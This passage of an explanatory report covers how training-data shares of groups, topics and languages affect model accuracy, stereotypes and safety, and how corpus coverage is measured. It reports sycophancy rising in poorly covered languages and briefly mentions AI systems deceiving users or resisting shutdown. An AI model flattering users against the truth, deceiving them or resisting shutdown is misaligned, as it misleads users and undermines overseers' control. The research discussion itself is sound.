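Suppose n is 1,000,000 and p is 0.5. A group with a 0.1% share has 1,000 examples, and the factor (αn)^(−p) is 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. Raising the share to 1% gives the group 10,000 examples and lowers the factor to 0.010, which cuts the first term by about two-thirds and leaves the other two terms unchanged.

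Most real cases are less favourable. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, including photographs of skin lesions, book reviews and census records, and found values of p between about 0.02 and 0.54. With p = 0.02, the same tenfold increase cuts the first term by less than 5%. The researchers also warn that very different values can fit the same data. In one test, they drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews and used the formula to choose the best mix of two genres for a new set of 40,000. The recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%, depending on the sample.

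The formula's general lesson is that even a developer who cares only about average accuracy should give small groups a larger share of the training data than their share of the population. This is because an extra example teaches the model more about a group it has rarely seen. If σ and p are the same for every group, the best share of the data for a group that makes up a fraction γ of the population is proportional to γ^(1/(p+1)). For a minority of 10% and p = 0.5, this comes to about 19%. Real groups often differ in σ and p, so the 19% is only an illustration.

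In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, overall error on the skin photographs rose sharply when patients aged 55 or over made up less than a fifth of the training data. Across the middle range of shares, overall error hardly changed, but each group's error could change considerably. A developer can therefore often choose a share that favours the group with worse results without raising overall error much. Giving a group's existing examples more weight, as OpenAI did with its filtered images, helped most when the group's share was very small. It helped less than collecting a better-balanced dataset, and it made results worse on the book reviews.

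### When a group's share hardly matters

More data for a group sometimes makes no difference to the model's accuracy on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned classifiers on datasets of a fixed size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A model that looked for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays was as accurate on older patients when the fine-tuning data included no older patients as when it included only older patients. But a model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data included none from that source.

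The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. Some groups gained nothing even though they were rare in the original data or the model had initially performed badly on them. Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share matters when the model represents that group differently from others. They illustrate this with a model that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. The model can do this without using a digit's colour, so training only on red digits does not reduce its accuracy on green ones. But it has to distinguish the digits themselves, so training only on digits below 5 reduces its accuracy on 5 and above.

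They also proved a limit on the effect. Let ε measure how far apart the two groups are in the model's internal representation, among examples with the same correct answer. It is 0 if the groups are indistinguishable and 1 if they don't overlap. For two models that share this representation and differ only in the groups' shares during fine-tuning,

|change in accuracy for a group| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|.

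If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing a group's share of the data can't move the model's accuracy on that group by more than 4 percentage points. This resembles a group whose σ is close to zero in Rolf and colleagues' formula.

Balancing the fine-tuning data by gender or race had little effect on two large radiology models, while balancing it by the angle or type of X-ray improved their accuracy by two or three points. These models had already been trained on more than a million images, which probably made them less dependent on the fine-tuning data. Alloula and colleagues found the same pattern, with larger effects, when they trained smaller models from scratch.

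Language models may still need more text from minorities. The experiments covered only binary classifiers, and the only text task was recognising toxic comments. A dialect changes the words, so a language model may well represent it separately, and then more dialect text should help. Alloula and colleagues also warn that a coarse division such as white and non-white can hide differences within each group, and that others could misuse their results to justify not investing in data on marginalised groups.

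### Balanced scans before real ones

The order in which a model sees balanced data can matter as much as the balance. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, trained classifiers to recognise COVID-19 in chest scans. They first adapted an image generator to produce scans for a given sex, age band and diagnosis, then generated 40,000 images, 2,000 for each of the 20 combinations. The table shows the classifiers' scores across ten groups defined by sex and age, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

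| Training data | Average score | Worst group's score |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A rebalanced subset of the real images | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 500 real images mixed with the balanced synthetic ones | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Balanced synthetic images first, then 585 real ones | 0.81–0.83 | 0.52 |

The last two rows use almost the same data, so the large difference in the worst group's score comes mainly from the order of training. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the model learns general features from the synthetic images, and that a little real data at the end corrects its decisions. They also tried pretraining on synthetic images that matched the real patients' mix of ages, sexes and diagnoses. These classifiers did worse than the one trained only on real images, even after further training on all the real images.

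Demographic balance may explain less of the balanced images' advantage over the realistic ones than it seems to. The balanced set also contained equal numbers of healthy and infected patients in every group, which could help on its own. A separate classifier identified the intended age band in only about a third of the synthetic images, when guessing would get a fifth, so the ages may not have been well balanced. The comparison with 1% of the real data also leaves out the 62,829 other real images used to train the generator. The paper's description suggests that the classifiers were tested on these same images, which would give the synthetic data an unfair advantage over the real data. This overlap would not explain why balanced synthetic images beat realistic ones, since both came from the same generator. The study covers one dataset and one generator, so other hospitals' data could give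 different results.

### When stereotypes form, and what the mixture does to them

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on stereotypes. It tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are versions of models saved at different points in training, on two sets of paired sentences, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. For example, one sentence in a pair might call Italians lazy and the other call them diligent. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

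In a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the stereotype score rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still acquiring basic language skills. It then changed little through midtraining and post-training.

Yahia and colleagues think this happens because stereotypes are patterns of words that occur together, which are what a language model learns first. To test this, they measured how strongly pairs of words are associated in the corpus:

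PMI(a, b) = log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. In two model families, the models preferred a stereotyped sentence more strongly when its words had higher PMI in the training corpus. This relationship was absent before training and became clear within about 2,000 steps. It is only a correlation, but it held after controlling for word frequency and sentence length.

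If models learn stereotypes from their pretraining corpus, changing the corpus should change the stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models, each with a billion parameters, that differed only in their pretraining data. Five of them were trained on mixtures of two large corpora, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% | 56.17% |
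| 25% | 61.82% | 57.66% |
| 50% | 61.40% | 58.56% |
| 75% | 63.49% | 58.62% |
| 100% | 61.92% | 59.15% |

StereoSet scores go up and down with no clear pattern, which Yahia and colleagues take as evidence that mixing has irregular effects, but the variation could equally be due to chance. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, and each mixture had only one training run. When they compared ten smaller models trained on identical data from different random starting points, the StereoSet scores varied by 2.9 points, more than the 2.5 points between these mixtures. CrowS-Pairs scores rise steadily across the same five mixtures, but that rise is also within the variation between random starts.

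A much stricter filter, which kept only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline that a classifier rated most educational, lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.15% to 52.00%, but the StereoSet score fell by only two points. A lower score is not necessarily good for the groups concerned. FineWeb-Edu, another corpus that keeps only educational text, had by far the smallest share of African American Language in Deas and colleagues' counts. A developer could therefore reduce a model's preference for stereotyped sentences while training it on almost no text in a minority's dialect.

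Removing Reddit from Dolma brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. A developer who used only one of the tests could draw the wrong conclusion about race. The 25 recipes show how sensitive stereotypes are to the choice of sources. None of them deliberately changed the amount of text about a particular group, so they don't show what more data about women or a minority would do.

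### More text about women, or different text?

Giving a group a larger share of the data may not weaken a stereotype about it. Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences about nurses, 90 of them about women, and 100 about engineers, 20 of them about women. The odds that a nurse is a woman are 9 to 1 and the odds for an engineer are 1 to 4, so the odds for nurses are 36 times those for engineers. If the developer doubles all the text about women, they rise from 20% to 33% of engineers and from 90% to 95% of nurses. The odds are now 18 to 1 and 1 to 2, and their ratio is still 36. Women appear more often, but the association between gender and occupation is as strong as before.

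To weaken the association between gender and occupation, the developer has to change which words appear together. One way is to add a copy of every gendered sentence with the gender reversed, so that each mention of a female nurse is matched by one of a male nurse. Each occupation then appears equally often with women and men.

The developers of Pythia, a family of open models from 2023, did an early study of how changing the frequency of gendered words in pretraining data affects gender bias. Biderman and colleagues say that research on gender bias has yet to build on this work.

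*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) tested gender swapping from the start of training, using a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a child hears by age 13. Male terms were twice as common as female ones in the corpus. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word made the corpus about 59% larger. The model learned more slowly at first, but with longer training it almost caught up with a model trained without the swapped copies. Its bias also stopped growing, when it would normally have kept increasing.

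The larger corpus could have caused this by itself, so Trhlik and colleagues trained another model with the same number of randomly chosen sentences repeated. Its language skills declined about as much, but its bias fell only slightly. Across the models they compared, those with better language skills also tended to score as more biased, so without this control a method could appear to reduce stereotypes simply by making a model worse. Repeating the swap with several random starting points gave similar results.

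In a more varied form of swapping, another language model rewrote the corpus, randomly changing the gender and race of the people mentioned. This reduced bias further and slightly improved language skills. Deleting toxic sentences also reduced bias, and by more than deleting the same number of harmless ones. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences reduced bias only a little, perhaps because the rewriting model introduced its own biases.

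These are the best direct tests of whether changing data about a group changes a model's stereotypes about it, and they suggest that it can. But the tests used tiny models that fill in missing words and can't hold a conversation. Trhlik and colleagues found that their model responded to other methods of reducing bias much as BERT did, but BERT dates from 2018 and is far smaller than current language models. They also measured bias with the same kind of sentence pairs as Yahia and colleagues, so a lower score doesn't show that an assistant would give women better careers advice.

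### When groups really differ

Swapping assumes that every statement should be as likely about one group as about another. This is reasonable for statements about who works as a nurse or an engineer. In medicine, the aim is to match the real pattern of disease in each group. Swapping would produce sentences about men with ovarian cancer, and a model that treated every disease as equally common in every group would be less useful to a doctor.

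In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) tested whether the links models make between diseases and demographic groups reflect their training data. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for gender and racial groups in The Pile, a public training corpus. They then measured the probability that models trained only on The Pile assigned to sentences stating, for example, that patients with a given disease are usually Black. For 15 of the diseases, they could compare the resulting rankings of groups with official US statistics.

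The models' rankings of demographic groups for each disease had almost no correlation with the real rates. The rankings usually matched how often the Pile mentioned each group with the disease somewhat better, especially for gender, but this match was weaker in larger models. For race, the group that a model ranked first for a disease often differed from the group mentioned most often with it. The match was no closer for diseases that the Pile mentioned more often. The Pile mentioned white people most often with 87 of the 89 diseases, whereas Indigenous people often had the highest rates in the official statistics.

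Part of this mismatch comes from the design of the test. A disease can have its highest rate among Indigenous people even when most patients are white. If a group makes up 1% of the population and has twice everyone else's rate, it accounts for only about 2% of patients. A model is right to reject the claim that patients are "usually" from that group, but the comparison with disease rates counts this as a mismatch. The method also counts "white" in phrases such as "white blood cells" as a mention of race. Neither problem explains why the correlation with real rates was also close to zero for men and women, who are similar in number.

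Further training did not solve the problem. None of the other public models that Chen, Gallifant and colleagues tested reflected the real rates accurately, even though some had extra medical training. All the post-trained versions of Llama 2 associated diseases with women more often and with Black people less often than the base model did, without becoming more accurate. The associations also varied by language. Qwen1.5 tended to associate diseases with Asian patients in English and Chinese and with Black patients in Spanish and French, although the statements were about the same country.

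To help a model get disease rates right, a developer would probably do better to add accurate text about those rates than to add more mentions of a group. *Cross-Care* did not test this, but its results suggest that a model won't learn the rates from mentions alone.

### Choosing the share of women

Biderman and colleagues ask what share of the training images should show women if a developer wants an image generator to draw women in each profession as often as US labour statistics record them there. Setting the share equal to the target doesn't work, and the researchers know of no training method that does.

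One obstacle is that models can exaggerate the imbalances in their data. Suppose a model squares the odds in its data. If 30% of the pictures of one profession show women, the odds are 3 to 7, the squared odds are 9 to 49, and about 16% of the outputs show women. To get 30% in the outputs, the developer would need about 40% in the data. In a profession where 70% of the pictures show women, the same model would produce 84%, and the developer would need to lower the share in the data to about 60%. Adding pictures of women to every profession would therefore bring the first profession's outputs closer to 30% but push the second's further above 70%.

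The developer can't simply compute the right shares, because real models don't all square the odds. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence from image classifiers that bias grows mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than the thing the model is supposed to identify, and that the effect varies with the model's size and overconfidence.

Language models show a similar gap between data and output. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) counted gendered words in sentences about 220 occupations in the Dolma corpus, then had the OLMo models trained on it write more than three million long-form responses about people in those jobs. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Women were rarer in the corpus than in US labour statistics, and slightly rarer still in the base model's output. The base model's output still followed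 the corpus closely across occupations, so the corpus clearly matters, even though it doesn't determine exactly how often women appear.

Post-training changes the rate again. Thaler and colleagues found that instruction tuning made women more common in the output, but stereotypes about which jobs they do remained. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, report the same pattern when models invent a character for a given occupation. As in the example of nurses and engineers, the number of women rises across occupations, but the association between gender and job remains. Even if a developer found the right pretraining share for every profession, post-training could undo the match.

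Labels can also skew a model's output. If captions say "female plumber" for women and just "plumber" for men, a user who asks for a plumber will mostly get pictures of men, even if half of all the pictures of plumbers in the training data show women. As with planted documents, the output depends on the group's share of the training examples that resemble the request.

OpenAI avoided the problem with DALL·E 2 by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. Biderman and colleagues object that this produces superficially diverse pictures but leaves the underlying bias in place. However, editing prompts lets a developer directly choose how often a group appears in the pictures, which no change to the training data can yet do.

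To reach the target through the data, a developer would have to train models at several shares, measure their outputs after post-training, and estimate which share gives the desired result. This is feasible for one profession, but with 220 the developer would need a separate estimate for each, and correcting one could shift others because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. A change in post-training could then make the estimates outdated.

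## Which topics and which groups need explicit coverage?

A developer who can't tune a separate share of the corpus for each of 220 occupations can't do it for every topic and group of people either, so someone has to choose which portions to set deliberately and how. Coverage usually means having enough text that is varied and accurate enough for the purpose, but some material should be left out entirely.

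### Presence, absence and context

Explicit coverage can take three forms. A developer can guarantee that the training data includes certain material, such as accurate advice on what to do when someone stops breathing. They can guarantee that it excludes other material, such as a protocol for growing a dangerous virus. They can also admit some material only with context, such as wartime propaganda with a historian's explanation or a label.

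A whole topic rarely fits a single form. The table shows one way to divide six topics, based partly on the experiments with removing and rewriting harmful text and partly on judgement.

| Topic | Absent | Only with context | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Instructions for making pathogens or nerve agents | Accounts of past attacks | Ordinary biology and chemistry, refusals of dangerous requests |
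| Self-harm | Instructions for lethal methods | Posts that encourage suicide | Conversations in which someone gets help |
| Medical emergencies | – | False remedies | Accurate first aid |
| Abuse | Sexual abuse material involving children | Abusers' justifications | Survivors' accounts, ways to find help |
| Hate speech | – | Insults and propaganda | Ordinary writing by the groups they target |
| Conduct of AI systems | Perhaps details of how developers monitor models | Stories of AI systems that deceive people | Examples of good conduct, with reasons |

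The table lists nothing under "Absent" for medical emergencies because users will ask about false remedies. A model can more easily correct the common belief that a poisoned person should always be made to vomit if its training data includes that belief alongside the correction. The row on AI systems is the least certain, because good examples changed models' answers to scenario questions much more reliably than their behaviour in realistic tasks.

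### What the published lists contain and omit

Developers already test finished models against lists of dangerous topics. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025) describes a list of 12 hazards that MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops benchmarks for the AI industry, produced for general-purpose chatbots. Five can lead to physical harm: violent crime, sex-related crime, the sexual exploitation of children, self-harm (including suicide), and weapons that kill indiscriminately, such as nerve gas. Another five are nonviolent crime, hate, defamation, privacy violations, and intellectual property violations. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice on health, law, finance or elections, are harmful only in some settings.

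For most crimes, weapons and self-harm, the standard lets a chatbot describe the subject but not enable, encourage or endorse the harm. It does not allow even a description of child sexual exploitation. It allows hateful content in educational or documentary settings if the content portrays the victims respectfully. These rules apply to a chatbot's answers, but they correspond fairly well to the choice between leaving a topic out of a corpus and including it with context.

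One of the guidelines for human raters could also help a developer design a filter. Under it, chatbots can give general information that is common knowledge and too vague to act on, but they must not help someone cause harm by providing obscure facts or assembling public facts into a plan. A filter could apply the same distinction between general and obscure information, keeping an encyclopaedia's account of anthrax and deleting a specialised protocol. But it can't do much to stop a capable model from assembling public facts into a plan.

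A list of forbidden answers is a poor guide to what a model needs to learn. For specialised advice, Ghosh and colleagues' raters check whether an answer includes a disclaimer, not whether it is correct. A chatbot could therefore pass with the wrong treatment for a burn if it also suggested consulting a doctor, while the right treatment would fail without a disclaimer. A refusal also passes, so a model trained on no first-aid text could do well.

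Ghosh and colleagues found a similar problem in a pilot test that paired images with questions, such as a picture of a bleach bottle with "Should I drink this?" Commercial systems gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time, and open ones up to 14%. But some of the open systems seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the request. A developer who looked only at the score would not learn that the model needed more data on poisons.

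The 12 hazards do not include social bias. MLCommons says the benchmark excludes hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions because it tests only single exchanges. A working group is developing a bias test that uses pairs of prompts differing only in gender. So far, the test covers only stereotypes found in English-speaking parts of the US. The list also has no category for an AI system's own conduct, such as deceiving its user or resisting shutdown. A developer who used the list to plan a corpus would have no reason to consider stories about misbehaving AI systems.

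Other lists fill some of these gaps. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) describes SafetyBench, which includes bias, mental health and physical health, and TrustLLM, which includes truthfulness and machine ethics. It also points out that the researchers behind such benchmarks define the categories first and then find or write prompts to match. The benchmarks therefore don't test for harms the researchers didn't think of. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) reports that MLCommons compared an early version of its list with 17 others and found similar categories. That agreement is reassuring only if the people who wrote the lists didn't all overlook the same harms.

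Every category needs enough examples, so adding categories requires more data. For this reason, *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), which describes a small safety classifier, merges the 12 hazards into seven. It also widens the advice category to include harmful advice that the standard leaves out.

### How much text does a group need?

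For a group of people, the main decision is usually how much text to include. A developer could base the target on the group's share of the population, its share of the model's users, the minimum number of examples needed for acceptable accuracy, or the group's legal protection. These criteria can lead to very different targets.

Maltese is a good example because it has only about half a million speakers but is one of the European Union's 24 official languages. The table applies several measures to a 5.9-trillion-token corpus, the size of Olmo 3's.

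| Yardstick | Share of corpus | Tokens of Maltese |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world population | 0.006% | 360 million |
| Share of EU population | 0.11% | 6.6 billion |
| Minimum count, from tests of small models | 0.0008–0.006% | 47–330 million |
| Equal shares for all official EU languages | 4.2% | 246 billion |

The last row shows an extreme interpretation of legal protection. Official status gives Maltese a claim to equal treatment but doesn't specify a number of tokens. It is also unclear which population to use, and the two population shares differ by a factor of 18.

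The minimum count comes from *Pre-training Data Quality and Quantity for a Low-Resource Language* (Micallef, Gatt and colleagues, 2022). They collected 466.6 million tokens of Maltese, the largest such corpus that they knew of. The target based on the EU population would require 14 times as much text, and equal shares more than 500 times as much. A developer could reach either only by repeating text heavily or using vast amounts of synthetic text.

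Micallef and colleagues trained small models on this corpus and compared them with models trained only on the Maltese Wikipedia, which has about 1.9 million tokens. For models trained on Maltese alone, the larger corpus raised accuracy at labelling parts of speech only from 97.3% to 98.6%, but it raised the score for judging whether a comment was positive or negative from 54 to 79 out of 100. About a tenth of the corpus was enough to sharply narrow the gap between these models and multilingual ones, but recognising names took about 70%. The minimum amount of data therefore depends on the task, and nobody has measured it for a task as demanding as giving medical advice as a modern assistant.

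Larger models still seem to need a minimum. *MELABenchv1* (Micallef and Borg, 2025) tested 55 language models with up to 15 billion parameters on 11 tasks in Maltese. Training on Maltese mattered more than a model's size or the number of languages it was trained on. The best results generally came from models whose instruction tuning also included Maltese, so developers may need to set a target for post-training too. However, the models differed in many other ways, and frontier models may learn more from the same amount of Maltese.

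The share of users is most misleading as a guide to how much data a group needs when models already serve that group badly. If one message in 100,000 were in Maltese, the target would be 59 million tokens. Micallef and Borg found that models generally did worse with instructions in Maltese than in English, so the many Maltese speakers who also know English have good reason to use it with a chatbot. A developer would then see little demand for Maltese, add little Maltese data, and give speakers even more reason to write in English.

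The number of tokens also doesn't measure variety. By Micallef and colleagues' count, about 83% of their corpus comes from governments, parliaments, courts and EU institutions, and only 3% from blogs. Maltese's official status helped to create this text, but a model trained on it would get far more examples of official writing than of, say, a frightened parent describing a child's symptoms.

A minimum count is the best starting point because it is the only one of the four that depends on how well the model works for the group. Population can help a developer decide which languages to improve first, and legal protection can identify groups that the developer must not neglect just because they are small. Someone still has to decide what accuracy is acceptable and on which tasks.

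### Dangerous topics in poorly covered languages

A developer can meet its targets for a topic and for a language and still have almost no text on that topic in that language. In a corpus of a million documents where 1% are about self-harm and 0.5% are in Maltese, 50 documents would be expected to be both if topic and language were independent. But if most of the Maltese text comes from official sources, the real number could be close to zero.

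Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested topics and languages together. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The researchers translated prompts on 33 topics into 38 languages and wrote two fixed responses to each, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused. They then calculated the average log-probability per token that a model gave each response:

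S(x, y) = (1/N) Σ_i log P(t_i | x, t_1, …, t_{i−1})

Four of the topics were safety-critical, including illegal activities and substance use, and 17 were neutral, such as technology and entertainment. The model counts as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing response scores higher than the other response.

The table gives the rate of agreement in 19 well-covered languages, 14 less-covered ones such as Hindi and Tamil, and five that are almost absent from standard instruction data, including Khmer and Lao. The last two columns show the rise, in percentage points, from the well-covered languages to the almost absent ones.

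| Model | Well covered | Less covered | Almost absent | Rise, neutral topics | Rise, safety-critical topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 10.2 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 17.9 | 14.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 29.0 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 12.7 | 13.7 |
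| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | 34.6 | 40.9 |

For most models, agreement rose by similar amounts on neutral and safety-critical topics. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gave users of poorly covered languages no extra protection on safety-critical topics. On these topics, several models preferred the agreeing response more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

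A less alarming explanation for much of the rise is poorer comprehension. A model that understood neither response would choose the agreeing one about half the time on every topic, unless some superficial feature made one response more probable. Qwen's increase from 26% to 45% is what one would expect if it simply understood less. Shah and colleagues argue that comparing fixed responses separates a model's preferences from its fluency, but the method can't separate preferences from comprehension or show what the model would write by itself.

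The two explanations call for different data. If the models don't understand Khmer, they need more ordinary Khmer text. If they understand it but their safety training doesn't carry over, they need Khmer examples of how to respond to dangerous requests. A developer could tell which explanation is right by also testing whether the models understand the same prompts.

Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M suggest that targeted coverage works, but only for the languages it includes. Their agreement rates were almost the same in less-covered languages as in well-covered ones, but much higher in the other five. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training data and tokenisers designed for Indian languages. A tokeniser splits text into tokens, and it breaks words in unfamiliar scripts into many small fragments. Shah and colleagues call this causal evidence, which is too strong because the six models differ in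 many other ways. They also tested no model above 24 billion parameters, and their translated prompts could not capture harms specific to one country.

Covering 33 topics in 38 languages makes 1,254 combinations, far too many for a developer to write material for each. The obvious place to start is the safety-critical topics, in every language the developer intends to serve.

### A rule about combinations

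Some kinds of training material are acceptable separately but not together. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, All Tech Is Human and several companies, recommends that developers of models that generate images, video or audio keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in their training data. The same principles require developers to remove abuse material, but this is not enough because a model can combine concepts that it learned separately. Friedrich and colleagues' image generator produced unsafe images after training on none, which is consistent with this reasoning.

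The rule bars training data that includes both adult content and depictions of children, so a developer can comply by leaving out either one. For a general-purpose image generator, leaving out the adult content seems better, since the model can still learn to depict families and schools.

According to Thorn (2024), ten companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, committed to the principles in April 2024, and an eleventh joined in July. They agreed to address the risk of having the two kinds of material side by side. The more specific recommendation to separate them is for open-source models and is limited to "best efforts". Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* lists separation among the company's commitments.

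A rule about a topic can treat groups unequally. Thorn warns that automated detectors may miss abuse images of dark-skinned children more often than those of light-skinned children, and recommends testing detectors on the full range of people. It also advises companies to apply safeguards in every language their data or products include, and not to offer a service in a language where they can't protect users. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but it could leave speakers of some languages, such as Khmer, with no service. Companies also can't stop people who download a model from using it in a language without safeguards.

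### Who should decide?

Developers currently make most decisions about which topics and groups need explicit coverage. They can inspect the corpus, test the effects of a change and correct mistakes quickly. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that official guidelines can miss the details of real use and lag behind the technology. But they point out that developers build their own values into models, for example through quality filters, while most users have little influence over the design. A company that leaves out a small language saves money, and most of the harm falls on the language's speakers. Even the MLCommons working group, which was open to everyone, consisted mainly of researchers and engineers.

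Members of an affected community know things that outsiders miss. MLCommons' main suppliers of Hindi prompts relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking Indian culture. The Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech therefore worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers to write 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and another 1,000 on sex-related crimes, as Ghosh and colleagues report. Ziems and colleagues propose involving users and other affected people at every stage of development. But members of a community also disagree with each other. Deas and colleagues' annotators hardly agreed on which texts in African American Language reinforced stereotypes, so a developer who consults a few people may learn only what those people think.

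The state can bind every developer, including those who would ignore a voluntary standard, and it can permit work that would otherwise be a crime. In the UK, developers could not directly test whether a model would generate child sexual abuse material, because creating it is illegal in all contexts. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes new legislation that will let authorised organisations run such tests under strict conditions. AISI and Thorn also published a safety protocol in December 2025 (Thorn, 2025). The next month, a member of Parliament asked the government to make the protocol's recommendations mandatory (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

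State control has its own dangers. A government that can require developers to exclude a topic could use that power to suppress criticism of its conduct or the history of a minority. Strict duties may also demand more than developers can do. AISI lists reliably detecting abuse material in training data as an unsolved problem, and developers can't guarantee the absence of material they can't reliably find.

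The case for letting the state set aims for the training data is strongest where material endangers people who have no say in the model's design, such as the victims of a weapon or of child abuse. The state has the weakest claim to decide how a minority is described, because the people affected know more and a government may be biased. Developers would still have to work out which changes to the corpus achieve the aims that others set.

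### When more data is not in a group's interest

Adding data about a group can expose its members, especially if the group is small. A post in Maltese that mentions a rare illness, a job and a village could identify its writer even without a name. If a developer sorts text by the writer's religion or sexuality to measure coverage, a hostile government could use the sorted text to find people to persecute. Ziems and colleagues note that many people whose writing trains language models never consented and don't know about it.

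Data collection can also exploit a community without exposing anyone. A company might gather a community's stories, use them to improve a model, and sell that model back to the same people. The community would get a better model, but no payment and no control over how else the company used the stories.

Micallef and colleagues reduced these risks by choosing specific sources instead of scraping the web at random, and by recording where each document came from so that they could remove it if a problem emerged. Removing a document keeps it out of future training, but it doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The risks are hard to avoid because the laws and parliamentary debates in their corpus, which reveal little about private lives, are a poor guide to everyday speech, and the personal writing that would fill this gap carries the greatest risk.

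Instead of scraping text, developers could pay willing speakers of a language to write new material, including realistic conversations about health or abuse that describe no real person. This would produce much less text than scraping, so it is better suited to covering safety-critical topics than to teaching a model the language in general. Some groups may still prefer a model that knows less about them, and a developer who treated that preference as a gap to fill would be taking the decision away from them.

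## How can the coverage of a corpus be measured?

A developer who wants at least 50 million tokens of Maltese, or no protocols for growing viruses, has to find out what the corpus contains. This takes five steps: define the portion of interest, label the documents, estimate the portion's share and the likely error, read a sample to judge its quality, and test whether the portion affects the model's behaviour. Automatic tools make labelling inexpensive, but for rare topics and small groups the errors can be larger than the portion.

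### Defining the portion and labelling documents

Ettinger and colleagues divided Olmo 3's web text into 24 topics with WebOrganizer, the tool from *Organize the Web*. WebOrganizer also assigns each page one of 24 formats, such as news article, tutorial or comment section. Topic and format are nearly independent, so using both can separate a hospital's article about depression from a forum where people describe living with it. But the "Health" topic also includes nutrition and veterinary medicine, and WebOrganizer labels a page on several topics with only the most prominent one.

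The researchers adapted the categories to what a language model could tell apart. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because the model could not reliably distinguish them. This makes the labels more consistent, but it can also erase a distinction that matters to people.

A model with 405 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pages, and the researchers trained classifiers with 140 million parameters to imitate it so that they could label the whole corpus. On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the topic classifier agreed with it 93.5% of the time overall and 87.1% on the topic with the lowest agreement. These figures exclude the 14% of pages where the large model was less confident. They also measure agreement with the large model, whose labels may differ from those human readers would choose.

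A developer should measure coverage after filtering, because quality filters change the mix of topics. Researchers who copied only the mix of topics and formats that FineWeb-Edu's educational filter produces, and chose pages at random within each topic and format, got 84% of the filter's average benefit on benchmarks. For another quality filter, the figure was 35%. By choosing a filter, a developer may therefore change the shares of many topics without having set any of them directly.

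### When almost every match is wrong

Suppose 100,000 of a corpus's 1 billion documents are about a dangerous topic. A classifier flags 95% of them (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of all other documents. The table shows the documents it flags and those that remain after a second classifier checks them and keeps 90% of those that are about the topic.

| Stage | On the topic | Not on the topic | Share on the topic |
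|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 100,000 | 999,900,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first classifier | 95,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.94% |
| Kept by a second that passes 1% of the wrong ones | 85,500 | 99,990 | 46% |
| Kept by a second that passes 20% of the wrong ones | 85,500 | 1,999,800 | 4.1% |

The first classifier flags about 10.1 million documents, and more than 99% of them are wrong. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, give the general formula for the share of flagged documents that are right:

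precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

Here x is the topic's true share, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. When x is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on f.

A developer who only wants to delete the dangerous documents might accept these errors, since deleting everything flagged would remove about 1% of the corpus. But the errors make the raw count a hundred times too high, so it is useless as a measure of coverage.

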